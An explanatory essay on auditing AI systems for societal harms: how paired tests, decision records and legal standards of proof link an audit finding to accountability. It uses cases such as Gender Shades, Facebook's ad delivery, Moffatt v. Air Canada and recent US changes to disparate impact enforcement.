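# Auditing the societal impacts of AI systems: how audit evidence can establish accountability for harm

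## What has to be proved before anyone answers for a harm

Employers use AI systems to sort job applications, hospitals use them to rank patients, and public agencies use them to look for fraud. An audit is one way to find out what such a system does. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed et al., 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified system against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. This definition is narrower than everyday usage. It excludes engineers testing their own code, because they aren't independent, and researchers studying fairness in a hypothetical model.

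*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines to bad publicity, but unless some consequence is possible, the actor is only providing information. Transparency is not enough either, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body scrutinising it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the definition to AI and adds that sanctions are only a means of getting the system changed.

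The body that establishes the facts need not be the one that imposes penalties. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and audit offices can usually expose a failing but not enforce a correction, which they leave to parliament. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes a similar arrangement, in which auditors have the right to information and someone else has the power to sanction. Most people who audit AI can investigate but cannot fine anyone, so any consequences depend on someone else acting on their findings. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and campaigners, and concluded that only a subset led to accountability. They counted results broadly, including media coverage, so binding consequences are presumably rarer than their review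 suggests. The successes they list include the reversal of an algorithm that had graded British school-leavers' exams, after legal work by the non-profit Foxglove.

### What a system did, and what it might do

Much of what is now called AI auditing concerns the companies that build models more than the people the models affect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for outside verification of the safety and security claims of the developers of the most capable models, with deep access to non-public information. Such an auditor might check whether a company protects its model against theft, or whether its safeguards against use in cyberattacks really exist. The proposal also covers social effects such as addiction to AI, so it overlaps with auditing societal effects. But an audit of effects examines what a system did, and to whom, when an organisation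 used it, rather than what a test before release suggests it would do.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish prospective from retrospective audits. They call a test prospective if it uses situations that have not yet arisen, even if the system is already in use. A test with invented cases may therefore run on a live product and still involve no one whom the product has affected. A test before release cannot show injury, since nobody has used the system yet, but a report in the developer's files can later show that the developer knew of a fault before it sold the product.

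Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because models, the software around them and users' habits all change. An audit of this month's version is therefore weak evidence about a decision made last spring. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that the version that made the decision may no longer be available to examine.

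### In-house, hired and independent auditors

An auditor may be an employee of the company (in-house), a firm that the company hires (hired), or an outsider with no contract (independent). These labels are used here because the literature has no agreed names. For example, Facebook engaged the organisation Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. This was a "third party" audit in the vocabulary of *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The same auditor is external in Cen and Alur's terms but internal under the definition of Birhane and colleagues, which covers any auditor with a contract with the company. It is safer to ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication.

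In-house auditors can see the code and the logs, but according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), outsiders do not find their work credible, partly because the results are rarely shared outside the company. Hiring a consultant only partly solves this problem. Raji and colleagues cite an audit of HireVue, a seller of hiring software, where the client's control over publication could distort what the public heard.

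Independent auditors, by contrast, struggle for access, companies may retaliate against them, and critics attack their methods. According to *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022), they have also probably broken the platform's terms of service, and it is an open question whether their findings could be used in court. Still, they have found problems that better-placed bodies missed. NIST, the US standards agency, regularly tested facial recognition products for years, but it measured differences between demographic groups only after an outside audit, Gender Shades, prompted it to. NIST then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

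### The links from a finding to a remedy

Suppose that the auditor is independent and the arithmetic is right. Before anyone answers for a harm, and before the injured person gets anything, six things have to hold:

1. The system behaved in a certain way.
2. People suffered harm.
3. The behaviour caused the harm.
4. An identifiable party controlled the system, or the part of it that went wrong.
5. That party breached a duty.
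6. A remedy exists, and some body has the power to order it.

Most of what has to be proved comes from ordinary law. In England, a claimant in negligence must establish a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a loss that the breach caused, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The law firm was summarising a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which says there is no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence to AI. The statement, as quoted in the Law Gazette, adds that negligence does not appear to have been applied to AI yet.

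A claim can fail at the later links even when it is clear what the system did. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, six of which concerned online platforms. In all six, the algorithm received full scrutiny but the claim failed, because Section 230, a US statute, shields platforms from much liability for what their users post. Six cases are too few for a statistical conclusion, as Stewart says, but they show that good evidence does not create a duty where the law recognises none. A remedy can also be missing, as in Stewart's example of a credit bureau that admits an error but does not update the record.

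### A résumé screener

In an invented example, a vendor (a developer that sells its system to others) offers a program that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and forty employers use it. An independent auditor runs a paired test, which submits two cases that differ in only one trait and compares how they are treated. She submits 1,000 pairs of résumés, each with one candidate who graduated in 1990 and one who graduated in 2015. The older candidate scores lower in 780 pairs, and the average penalty across all pairs is six points. If the program ignored the date, the older candidate should score lower in about 500 pairs, give or take about thirty, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The audit is sound, and it establishes that this version of the program marked down résumés with older dates in the week of the test.

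The audit does not establish that anybody suffered harm, because its 2,000 candidates are fictitious. The effect of a low score also depends on the employer. One of the forty employers rejects everyone who scores below 60, another has a recruiter read every application and ignore the score, and a third uses the score only to decide whom to interview first. To find out whether a real older applicant lost an interview, the auditor would need the employers' records, which the auditor has never seen.

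Suppose the employer with the bar at 60 has rejected a real applicant, aged 58, who scored 57. The average penalty of six points could explain her rejection, but the penalty on her own résumé might be one point or twelve. If she had scored 41, adding back even twelve points would not have been enough for her to pass. Passing would also have won her only an interview, so if the employer hires one in ten of the people it interviews, she lost about a one-in-ten chance of a job. The employer may add that a person made the decision, a defence that Cen and colleagues find in several cases. Canadian immigration authorities, for instance, said that a tool called Chinook 3+ merely displayed applicants' information to the officers who decided on visas. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) identifies an assumption in the law of evidence that underlies these difficulties, namely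 that the parties can obtain the proof the law requires of them. The applicant cannot, because the companies hold her score, the bar and the other candidates' files.

It is also unclear who had control, because the vendor trained the program but the employer chose the number 60. The paired test cannot show which of these choices is to blame, and how the law divides responsibility between vendor and employer is a large question in itself.

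A gap in scores also doesn't establish a breach until someone identifies the rule that was broken. The law may forbid employers from basing decisions on age. It may forbid a neutral rule that disadvantages older people without adequate justification, which US lawyers call disparate impact. Or the vendor may owe only reasonable care. An auditor who checks whether equal résumés get equal scores is applying a different standard from all three. The same mismatch can also make a company look better. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties organisation's test method while it faced legal actions over how it had obtained the images of faces.

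The applicant also needs somewhere to seek a remedy. If she learns of her score after the deadline for complaints, she will get nothing, even if everything else is proved.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal found every link proved. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. A screenshot proved what the chatbot had said, and Moffatt's enquiries about discounts and later emails were consistent with the claim of having relied on it. The loss was the difference between the C$1,630.36 Moffatt paid and the C$979.48 the reduced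 fares would have cost. Air Canada suggested that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people, but the tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline had a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and had not done so. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Nobody had to examine how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada supplied no information about it. Moffatt had a complete chain of evidence for one person, which the résumé auditor lacks. But unlike the auditor, Moffatt had no evidence of how often the system affected other people in the same way.

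### How sure the decider has to be

The proof required also depends on who decides. A newspaper can publish the result of the paired test as soon as its editors trust the method, subject only to defamation law. A regulator needs grounds for suspicion to open an inquiry, and the paired test supplies them. Some regulators never have to prove harm. According to Cen and Alur, New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and sets penalties of up to $1,500 per instance. The city can therefore fine an employer for skipping the audit whether or not any applicant missed out on a job.

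A civil court decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard preponderance of the evidence, and the US Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) that it is the default in civil litigation, including job discrimination cases under the federal statute Title VII. A stricter standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, applies where a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as removing citizenship. The workers, who were suing for overtime pay, argued that their employer should have to meet the stricter standard because it controlled much of the evidence. The Court disagreed because employers also hold most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. A legislature can help claimants who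 lack access to evidence by creating a presumption that shifts the burden of proof, without changing the standard.

In a criminal court the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and for many offences it must also prove a state of mind. The paired test is of little use for proving a state of mind because, as Cen and Alur concede, evidence of inputs and outputs cannot show what the people who built the system intended.

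Legal standards of proof are easy to confuse with statistical ones. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a legal proceeding. The auditor presumes that the system complies and sets in advance the rate of false alarms she will tolerate. At a rate of 5 percent, a compliant system would fail the audit one time in twenty. This does not mean that a system that fails has a 95 percent chance of being at fault. The figure also concerns only the system's behaviour, while a civil court also requires proof that breach and causation are more likely than not.

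Different kinds of evidence suit different links. Matched applications and test accounts show from outside how a system behaves. Records of real decisions show what actual people received. Experiments and studies of whole populations test whether the system caused the alleged harm, which is especially important when that harm is something like depression, which has many other causes. Source code, logs, the internal activity of a model and the company's own documents can show why the system behaved as it did, who controlled it and what they knew. Some laws require companies to commission audits, which vary considerably in what they measure. Investigators of a single accident or death work backwards from one injury, much as the tribunal did with Moffatt's screenshot.

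## Tests from outside with matched applications and test accounts

The paired test of the résumé screener is based on the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) devised in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In one version, hired testers apply for the same job or ask for the same mortgage in person. But two people always differ in more than their race, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. The correspondence version avoids both problems by sending applications from fictitious people. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used it in a much-cited 2004 study, in which résumés with distinctively white names drew about 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

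Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using this method on internet platforms. They doubted that publishing the code would be enough, because harmful treatment can arise when a program is combined with particular data. Expert programmers who had read the public part of Reddit's ranking code still disagreed about what it did. They thought it more promising to feed in inputs and observe the outputs. They also noticed that the target changes. The early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, and no individual landlord mattered much. A search engine with nearly the whole of a national market is one named company, so testing it is more like a prosecutor's investigation. The test must therefore be more accurate about that company than the housing audits had to be about any one landlord, since they averaged their results over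 many.

### The steps of a paired test

The auditor first chooses a trait, such as race or age, and a signal for it, such as a name, a date or a photograph, because a screener cannot see the trait directly. She then builds inputs that match in every other respect. With software, she can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name. A human recruiter would notice the duplicate, so researchers who test employers write varied résumés and assign the names at random. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) did this in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, with more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Over that many applications, differences in schooling and experience even out, so any remaining gap in employers' responses is due to the names, apart from chance variation.

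Auditors also need to control when they send the applications. If they send all the résumés with white-sounding names on Monday and all those with Black-sounding names on Friday, any difference in results may only reflect a change in the job market or a software update.

How the auditor repeats the test depends on the system. Some programs always give the same answer to the same résumé, so she needs to use different résumés and vacancies. Others, including many that use language models, can give different answers to the same résumé. For these, she should also submit identical copies to measure how often the result changes by chance. The test candidates should be neither strong nor weak, because if the screener accepts or rejects all of them, the test can't reveal a difference in treatment.

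The auditor also has to record the system's version, the date, the settings and every input and output, or nobody will be able to connect the result to a real decision later. She should also decide in advance what counts as success. Kline and colleagues counted any attempt by the employer to contact the applicant within 30 days.

Suppose that the auditor submits 1,000 résumés to a screener that either advances or rejects each candidate. Every résumé goes in once under a distinctively white name and once under a distinctively Black name. The screener advances only the white-named copy in 70 pairs and only the Black-named copy in 40. It treats both copies alike in the other 890, which therefore carry no information about which name does better. McNemar's test, the usual one for matched yes-or-no results, uses only the 110 pairs that split. If neither group of names had an advantage, each split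 would be like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect about 55 each way. The test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

z = (70 − 40) / √(70 + 40) = 30 / 10.49 ≈ 2.9

The copies with white-sounding names advanced more often by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, in about one in 200 such tests.

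This is good evidence that the version she tested favours white names on résumés like hers. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, her test also shows that the name decided the outcome in all 110 pairs, including the 40 in which it helped the Black-named candidate, because nothing else differed. The z of 2.9 is evidence only about whether the name helped one group more often than the other.

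The gap for real Black applicants may be larger or smaller than 3 points. Real résumés may mostly come from candidates so strong or so weak that the name never matters, or they may cluster near the pass mark, where it matters a great deal. The value of z is also the same whether the screener advances many applicants or few. If it advanced both copies in 600 pairs, the pass rates are 67 and 64 percent, but if it advanced both in only 10 pairs, they are 8 and 5 percent, which most people would consider a much worse disparity.

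The result also does not show that the name caused any particular applicant's rejection. With the generous screener, 360 Black-named copies failed, and 290 of these would have failed under the white name too. If a court asked whether discrimination more likely than not caused the rejection of a candidate picked at random from the 360, the answer would be no. An auditor can get around this by testing the applicant's own résumé. Cen and Alur note in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that such a localised audit, which tests whether the output for one individual would change with her race, can help people who seek a remedy. The auditor needs her actual application, the version of the screener that assessed it and permission to run the two together, and an outsider rarely has all three.

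### How many applications it takes to accuse one employer

An auditor can send thousands of matched pairs of applications to a program, but a human recruiter with one vacancy would soon become suspicious or overwhelmed. Kline and Walters (2019) therefore asked in *Audits as Evidence* how much a handful of applications can establish about a single job. They were thinking of regulators such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which has to choose particular employers to investigate and can't learn much about them from a national average.

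Consider a job that receives two white-named and two Black-named applications and calls back only the two white-named candidates. There are six ways to choose two applications out of four, so an employer who ignored race would produce this pattern one time in six among jobs that make two callbacks. That alone is weak evidence. But the same experiment covers many other jobs, and their behaviour is informative too. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 34 percent of the jobs with two callbacks called only the white-named pair, about twice what chance would produce. Kline and Walters estimated that at most 56 percent of the jobs with two callbacks did not discriminate. Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence from one job with what is known about jobs in general, then gives the largest probability that this employer is innocent:

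1/6 × 0.56 / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

The employer is thus at least 73 percent likely to be discriminating. The method is attractive because it needs only four applications to that employer, combined with data on other employers. But the estimate depends on how one models the other employers, and an employer's lawyer would certainly challenge that choice. Kline and Walters also applied the method to a later experiment on recent college graduates by John Nunley and colleagues. With few assumptions, they found that at least 85 percent of jobs with the same suspicious pattern were discriminating. A simpler model, which sorts jobs into those that discriminate and those that do not, put the figure for the same pattern at 62 percent.

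Kline and Walters used the simpler model to calculate error rates. Under its estimates, employers discriminate in only 17 percent of jobs, but severely in those. The regulator investigates when the probability of discrimination exceeds 80 percent, which is the right threshold if accusing an innocent employer is four times as bad as missing a guilty one. With four applications per job, hardly any employer exceeds that threshold. With ten, five under each kind of name, the regulator detects about 7.5 percent of the jobs where employers discriminate and makes a false accusation in fewer than 0.2 percent of the others.

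In a market of 1,000 jobs, that means about 13 correct accusations and at most one or two false ones. About 157 discriminating jobs would go undetected, so a clean result gives an employer very little evidence that it does not discriminate. The regulator could raise the detection rate to about 10 percent by sending strong résumés with Black names alongside weak ones with white names, but it would first need a round of testing to learn how employers respond to credentials.

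A conventional significance test does worse. Kline and Walters found that a regulator who investigated every result significant at the 1 percent level would make more accusations, most of them wrong. In their model, the great majority of jobs involve no discrimination, so even a small error rate among them produces many false accusations.

The revised version, Kline and Walters's *Reasonable Doubt* (2020), keeps the error rates but reverses another result. The first version found that a cautious regulator who distrusted the model should investigate many more jobs, while the revision found that such a regulator should investigate slightly fewer. I would not treat an accusation as secure merely because its probability is 81 percent.

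The probability also describes how an employer generally treats applicants for a job. Kline and Walters acknowledge that courts typically want to know whether a particular plaintiff suffered discrimination, although a systematic pattern matters when a group of workers asks to sue together. An 80 percent threshold suits a regulator deciding where to investigate, but a defendant in court could fairly object that part of the evidence against it comes from other employers' behavior.

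With more applications per company, auditors can rely less on data from other employers. Kline and colleagues sent each large company up to 1,000 applications, for as many as 125 vacancies in different counties. Overall, Black-named applicants were 2.1 percentage points less likely than white-named ones to hear back. The researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black-named applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent. So about one of the 23 is probably innocent, but the results don't show which. In a later paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), they gave 97 of the companies one of four grades. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white-named applicants 22 percent more often than Black-named ones, while the gap at the eleven with the best grade was very small. They withheld the companies' names from the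 paper until after peer review.

### Test accounts

An auditor of a platform usually needs accounts because, unlike a screener judging a file, a platform responds to a user's history. Sandvig and colleagues use the term "sock puppets" for accounts that a computer program operates while impersonating users. The auditor can give two accounts the same history except for one trait, and can study subjects that real users would hesitate to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty, but she feeds false data into the platform. She can instead pay real people in different places to run the same search and save the results, which may involve no deception. Asking users what they have seen is even less intrusive, but the auditor hasn't assigned them to groups at random, so it is hard to tell what caused any difference. State investigators also use test accounts, as New Mexico did with decoy accounts in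 its case against Meta.

A test account can also be a business customer's. Gender Shades, the audit that prompted NIST to measure demographic differences, tested facial analysis products that companies sold to software developers. The products classified a person's gender from a photograph, and the auditors tested them on portraits of politicians, roughly balanced by gender and between lighter and darker skin. A paired test wasn't possible, because no one can submit the same face with a different sex and skin type, so the audit compared error rates across different people. This leaves room for the objection that lighting or image quality explains the gap.

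*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the three companies named in the original audit, had all released new versions within seven months of it, without an order from any court or regulator. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, so the companies could evidently reduce these errors, whatever part lighting had played in them. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37 and 22.50 percent of darker-skinned women. Naming companies seems to work, but there are no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so how much they improved without being named is unknown.

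The follow-up also shows why auditors should publish their scoring rules. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women in its own replication, compared with 16.97 percent in the follow-up. IBM had counted only cases where its program was at least 99 percent confident.

### Facebook's advertisements and the Meta settlement

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) posed as ordinary advertisers to test whether Facebook's delivery system would produce a skewed audience even when the advertiser had excluded nobody. Earlier investigations had shown that advertisers could exclude groups of users. Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements and ran those they wanted to compare at the same time, with the same budget and target audience.

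Facebook reported the sex of the people an ad reached but not their race, so the researchers had to infer it. They used public voter records from North Carolina, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. Because Facebook reported delivery by region, the region indicated the viewer's race. The researchers also built a second audience with the regions swapped, to avoid mistaking regional differences for racial ones. About a tenth of the deliveries fell outside the chosen regions and could not be classified.

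In the most extreme case, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. Advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and those for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75 percent Black. Some housing advertisements reached audiences that were over 72 percent Black, while others reached audiences that were about 51 percent Black.

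Users might have caused the skew by clicking on what interested them. To test this, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the advertisements differently. Since users couldn't see the pictures, this suggests that Facebook classified the images automatically. Budget also affected delivery, with the audience for identical advertisements going from over 55 percent men at very low budgets to under 45 percent at high ones. An outside test can therefore sometimes help explain a disparity as well as detect it.

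Unlike the résumé auditor's candidates, the people in this test were real, and some of them did not see a job or housing advertisement. But the researchers did not know who those people were or whether any of them would have applied. Ali and colleagues also caution that they measured only their own advertisements and cannot draw conclusions about housing and job advertisements in general.

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case at once. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022), the settlement required Meta to stop using one targeting tool for housing advertisements and to build a new system to reduce the disparities in delivery. Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, to the government rather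 than to people who had missed advertisements.

The new system compares the people who were eligible to see a housing advertisement with those who saw it. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023), the targets covered the great majority of these advertisements. Meta had until the end of 2023 to reduce the difference by sex to 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of those covered, and the difference by estimated race or ethnicity to 10 percent or less for 81.0 percent. The consulting firm Guidehouse would verify the figures, and court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026.

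The record does not clearly show that the academic audit brought about this result. HUD had already brought its accusations against Facebook when the study appeared, and the Justice Department's announcement credits HUD's investigation without mentioning the study. The complaint also alleged that Meta's algorithms used protected traits such as race and sex as inputs, which a count of who saw an advertisement cannot establish by itself. The study did provide an answer to Facebook's public assertion that HUD had "no evidence" that the delivery system created discrimination.

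### Objections to the method

Companies can object that the inputs are artificial. An invented candidate may combine a degree, a career and an address in a way that no real applicant does, and a program may respond strangely to the combination. This objection is sound against a claim about how many people were harmed, where only records of real decisions can answer it, but it is much weaker against a claim about behaviour. Kline and colleagues sent their invented applicants to real vacancies, and real employers decided whom to call. Invented applicants also make the comparison possible, since no two real applicants differ only in their names. Their use can even favour a company. Kline and Walters point out that a test will miss discrimination at many jobs because the employer would not have called any of the fictitious applicants anyway.

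Names may signal social class as well as race, so an employer who avoids a name might be reacting to what it suggests about the applicant's parents. Kline and Walters argue that this would probably not help the employer in a US court, which would likely see the use of names as a pretext for discrimination. They cite a federal appeals court's 2006 discussion in a case the EEOC brought against Target. US law also makes no distinction between an employer who dislikes Black applicants and one who uses race to guess at productivity.

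That reply settles the legal question better than the scientific one. Using many names helps somewhat. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, and found that contact rates clustered around two values, one for the white names and one for the Black names. If employers were responding to the associations of individual names, the rates would probably vary more. But the pattern would look the same if employers associate Black names as a group with poverty. To separate the effect of race from that of class, an auditor has to vary signals of class independently, for example by changing the address or the school while keeping the name.

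The third difficulty is that systems change, so a company can dismiss any result as out of date. Cen and Alur observe that a test based on inputs and outputs does not depend on how the program works, so the auditor can rerun it after an update without redesigning it. Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up did this, and the improvement it found was itself a result. However, rerunning a test does not help with a past decision if the version that made it is gone. Cen and Alur also say that such tests reliably reflect how an AI system behaves in practice. This assumes that the auditor gets the same system as everyone else, but a company that recognises her account can give her a different one.

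### Legal risk and the right to sue

For years the main legal threat to testers in the United States was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. Sandvig and colleagues feared in 2014 that a platform could define "unauthorised" through its terms of service, which commonly forbid false accounts and automated downloading. One of them had received legal advice that automated collection of data from websites was almost certainly illegal. They preferred to hire human testers partly for this reason, though they remarked that it was absurd for the law to let people be paid to do what a program was forbidden to do.

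Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case about plans to test job websites with fictitious accounts, a federal district court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. That ruling does not bind other courts. The following year, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that a person entitled to obtain information does not violate it merely by obtaining the information for an improper purpose. The Court left open whether contractual terms, or only technical barriers, can determine who is entitled to access.

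Neither decision prevents a platform from closing an auditor's accounts or suing her for breach of contract. Deception can also injure third parties. In 2001 a professor at Columbia's business school sent restaurants letters falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued him and the university for libel and emotional distress. Ali and colleagues took more care by paying for their advertisements, linking them to real websites, and running most of the experiment in categories such as entertainment, where a skewed audience has little legal significance.

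Some testers can themselves sue. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a company told a Black tester that it had no apartments available and told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even if she had never intended to rent one, because the Fair Housing Act gives every person a right to truthful information about whether housing is available, and the false answer itself injured her. The white tester had no such claim because the company had told him the truth. An invented candidate has no legal rights, so an auditor who hopes to bring a case as well as publish a finding is presumably better off with real people who apply under their own names.

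## Records of real decisions and their outcomes

A paired test shows how a system treats candidates the auditor invented. To learn what happened to real applicants, she needs the organisation's own records, especially each person's score, decision, later outcome and group. With the decisions and groups, she can compare selection rates, the share of each group that received a favourable decision. The scores help her see whether a gap came from the system or from the recruiters who acted on its scores. The outcomes, such as a new employee's performance or a borrower's repayments, let her check whether the scores predicted what they were meant to predict. She also needs dates and version numbers, or she may average decisions from different versions of the system.

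Unlike matched test candidates, real people differ in many ways at once. If a screener advances fewer women than men, the women may have had less experience, or applied for more competitive jobs, or lost points for a career break unrelated to their ability. US discrimination law deals with these explanations in a fixed order.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the jobs, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against the company, holding that Title VII also covers neutral practices with discriminatory effects. Congress wrote this theory into the statute in 1991. A claim now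 has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

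The word "particular" in the first step affects which groups an auditor should compare. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the better jobs. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough because the workers had not identified which hiring practice produced the imbalance. An auditor of a résumé screener should therefore compare the people who entered the screener with the people who passed it. Comparing applicants with eventual hires would mix in the effects of interviews, references and salary offers.

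At the second step, the employer usually relies on a validation study, which tests whether people with high scores do the job better. Access to the model helps most at the third step. An auditor with access can lower the cutoff score, remove an input or train the model to predict something else, then see whether the gap shrinks and how much accuracy the employer would lose.

### Size and significance

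Suppose a screener advances 400 of 1,000 men and 270 of 900 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, and their ratio is 0.75. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, like this one, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The auditor also has to ask whether chance could explain the gap. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's selection rate would be the combined one, 670 out of 1,900, or about 35.3 percent. The gap divided by its standard error is then:

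z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.353 × 0.647 × (1/1000 + 1/900)) ≈ 4.6

A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about once in 200,000 times. With a tenth of the applicants, 40 of 100 men and 27 of 90 women, the ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to about 1.4 and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The margin of error on the 10-point difference is then more than 13 points, so the figures are compatible with a screener that slightly favours women.

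A significance test has the opposite weakness, because with large numbers even a small gap can be significant. If an employer advances 50 percent of 100,000 men and 49 percent of 100,000 women, z is about 4.5, almost the same as in the first example, although the ratio is 0.98. Courts therefore tend to look at both figures. A small z means that chance could explain the gap, and a ratio near one suggests that the gap is minor. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court said that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that it was due to chance. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on too few people.

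In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court held that even a small gap could satisfy the first step of a discrimination claim if it was statistically significant, and that the four-fifths guideline could not defeat the claim. About 1.3 percent of Black police officers and under 0.3 percent of white officers had tested positive for cocaine in a hair test that the plaintiffs said was unreliable. Nearly everyone passed, so the ratio of pass rates was about 0.99, but Black officers failed more than four times as often as white officers. Auditors would do well to report both pass and failure rates, because either alone can mislead.

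In the first example, if women had advanced at the men's rate, 360 would have advanced instead of 270. A court can use the difference of 90 to gauge the scale of the loss, but can't tell from it which 90 of the 630 rejected women would have advanced. The comparison also doesn't account for qualifications, so it doesn't show that all 90 lost out because of their sex.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

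For decades, an auditor with figures like these could take them to a federal agency. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He directed all agencies to give such cases low priority and to reassess pending ones. That September, an internal memo instructed EEOC staff to close, with limited exceptions, all charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The workers would get letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own.

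The Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026 and declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. It cited New Haven, whose fire department discarded promotion exam results because white firefighters had done better. The Office would keep the three steps but make each harder for the worker. An employer would only have to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and selection tests would count as job-related unless they had no plausible connection to the work. The worker would have to prove that an alternative was just as effective, taking cost into account. Under that reading, almost any résumé screener with some predictive value would pass the second step.

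The opinion does not bind the courts, and Congress has not changed Title VII. *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, and that states can do so under their own laws. The Office expressly excluded age discrimination from the opinion because a separate statute governs it, so its constitutional argument does not apply to the older applicants whom the invented résumé screener marked down. The executive order's instruction to federal agencies does cover those applicants' claims, though.

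Changes in lending have gone further, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has rewritten its own rule. Since July 21, 2026, the CFPB has no longer recognised disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the law firm Venable in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the change in federal court in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). HUD (2026) has proposed a new rule on disparate impact in housing.

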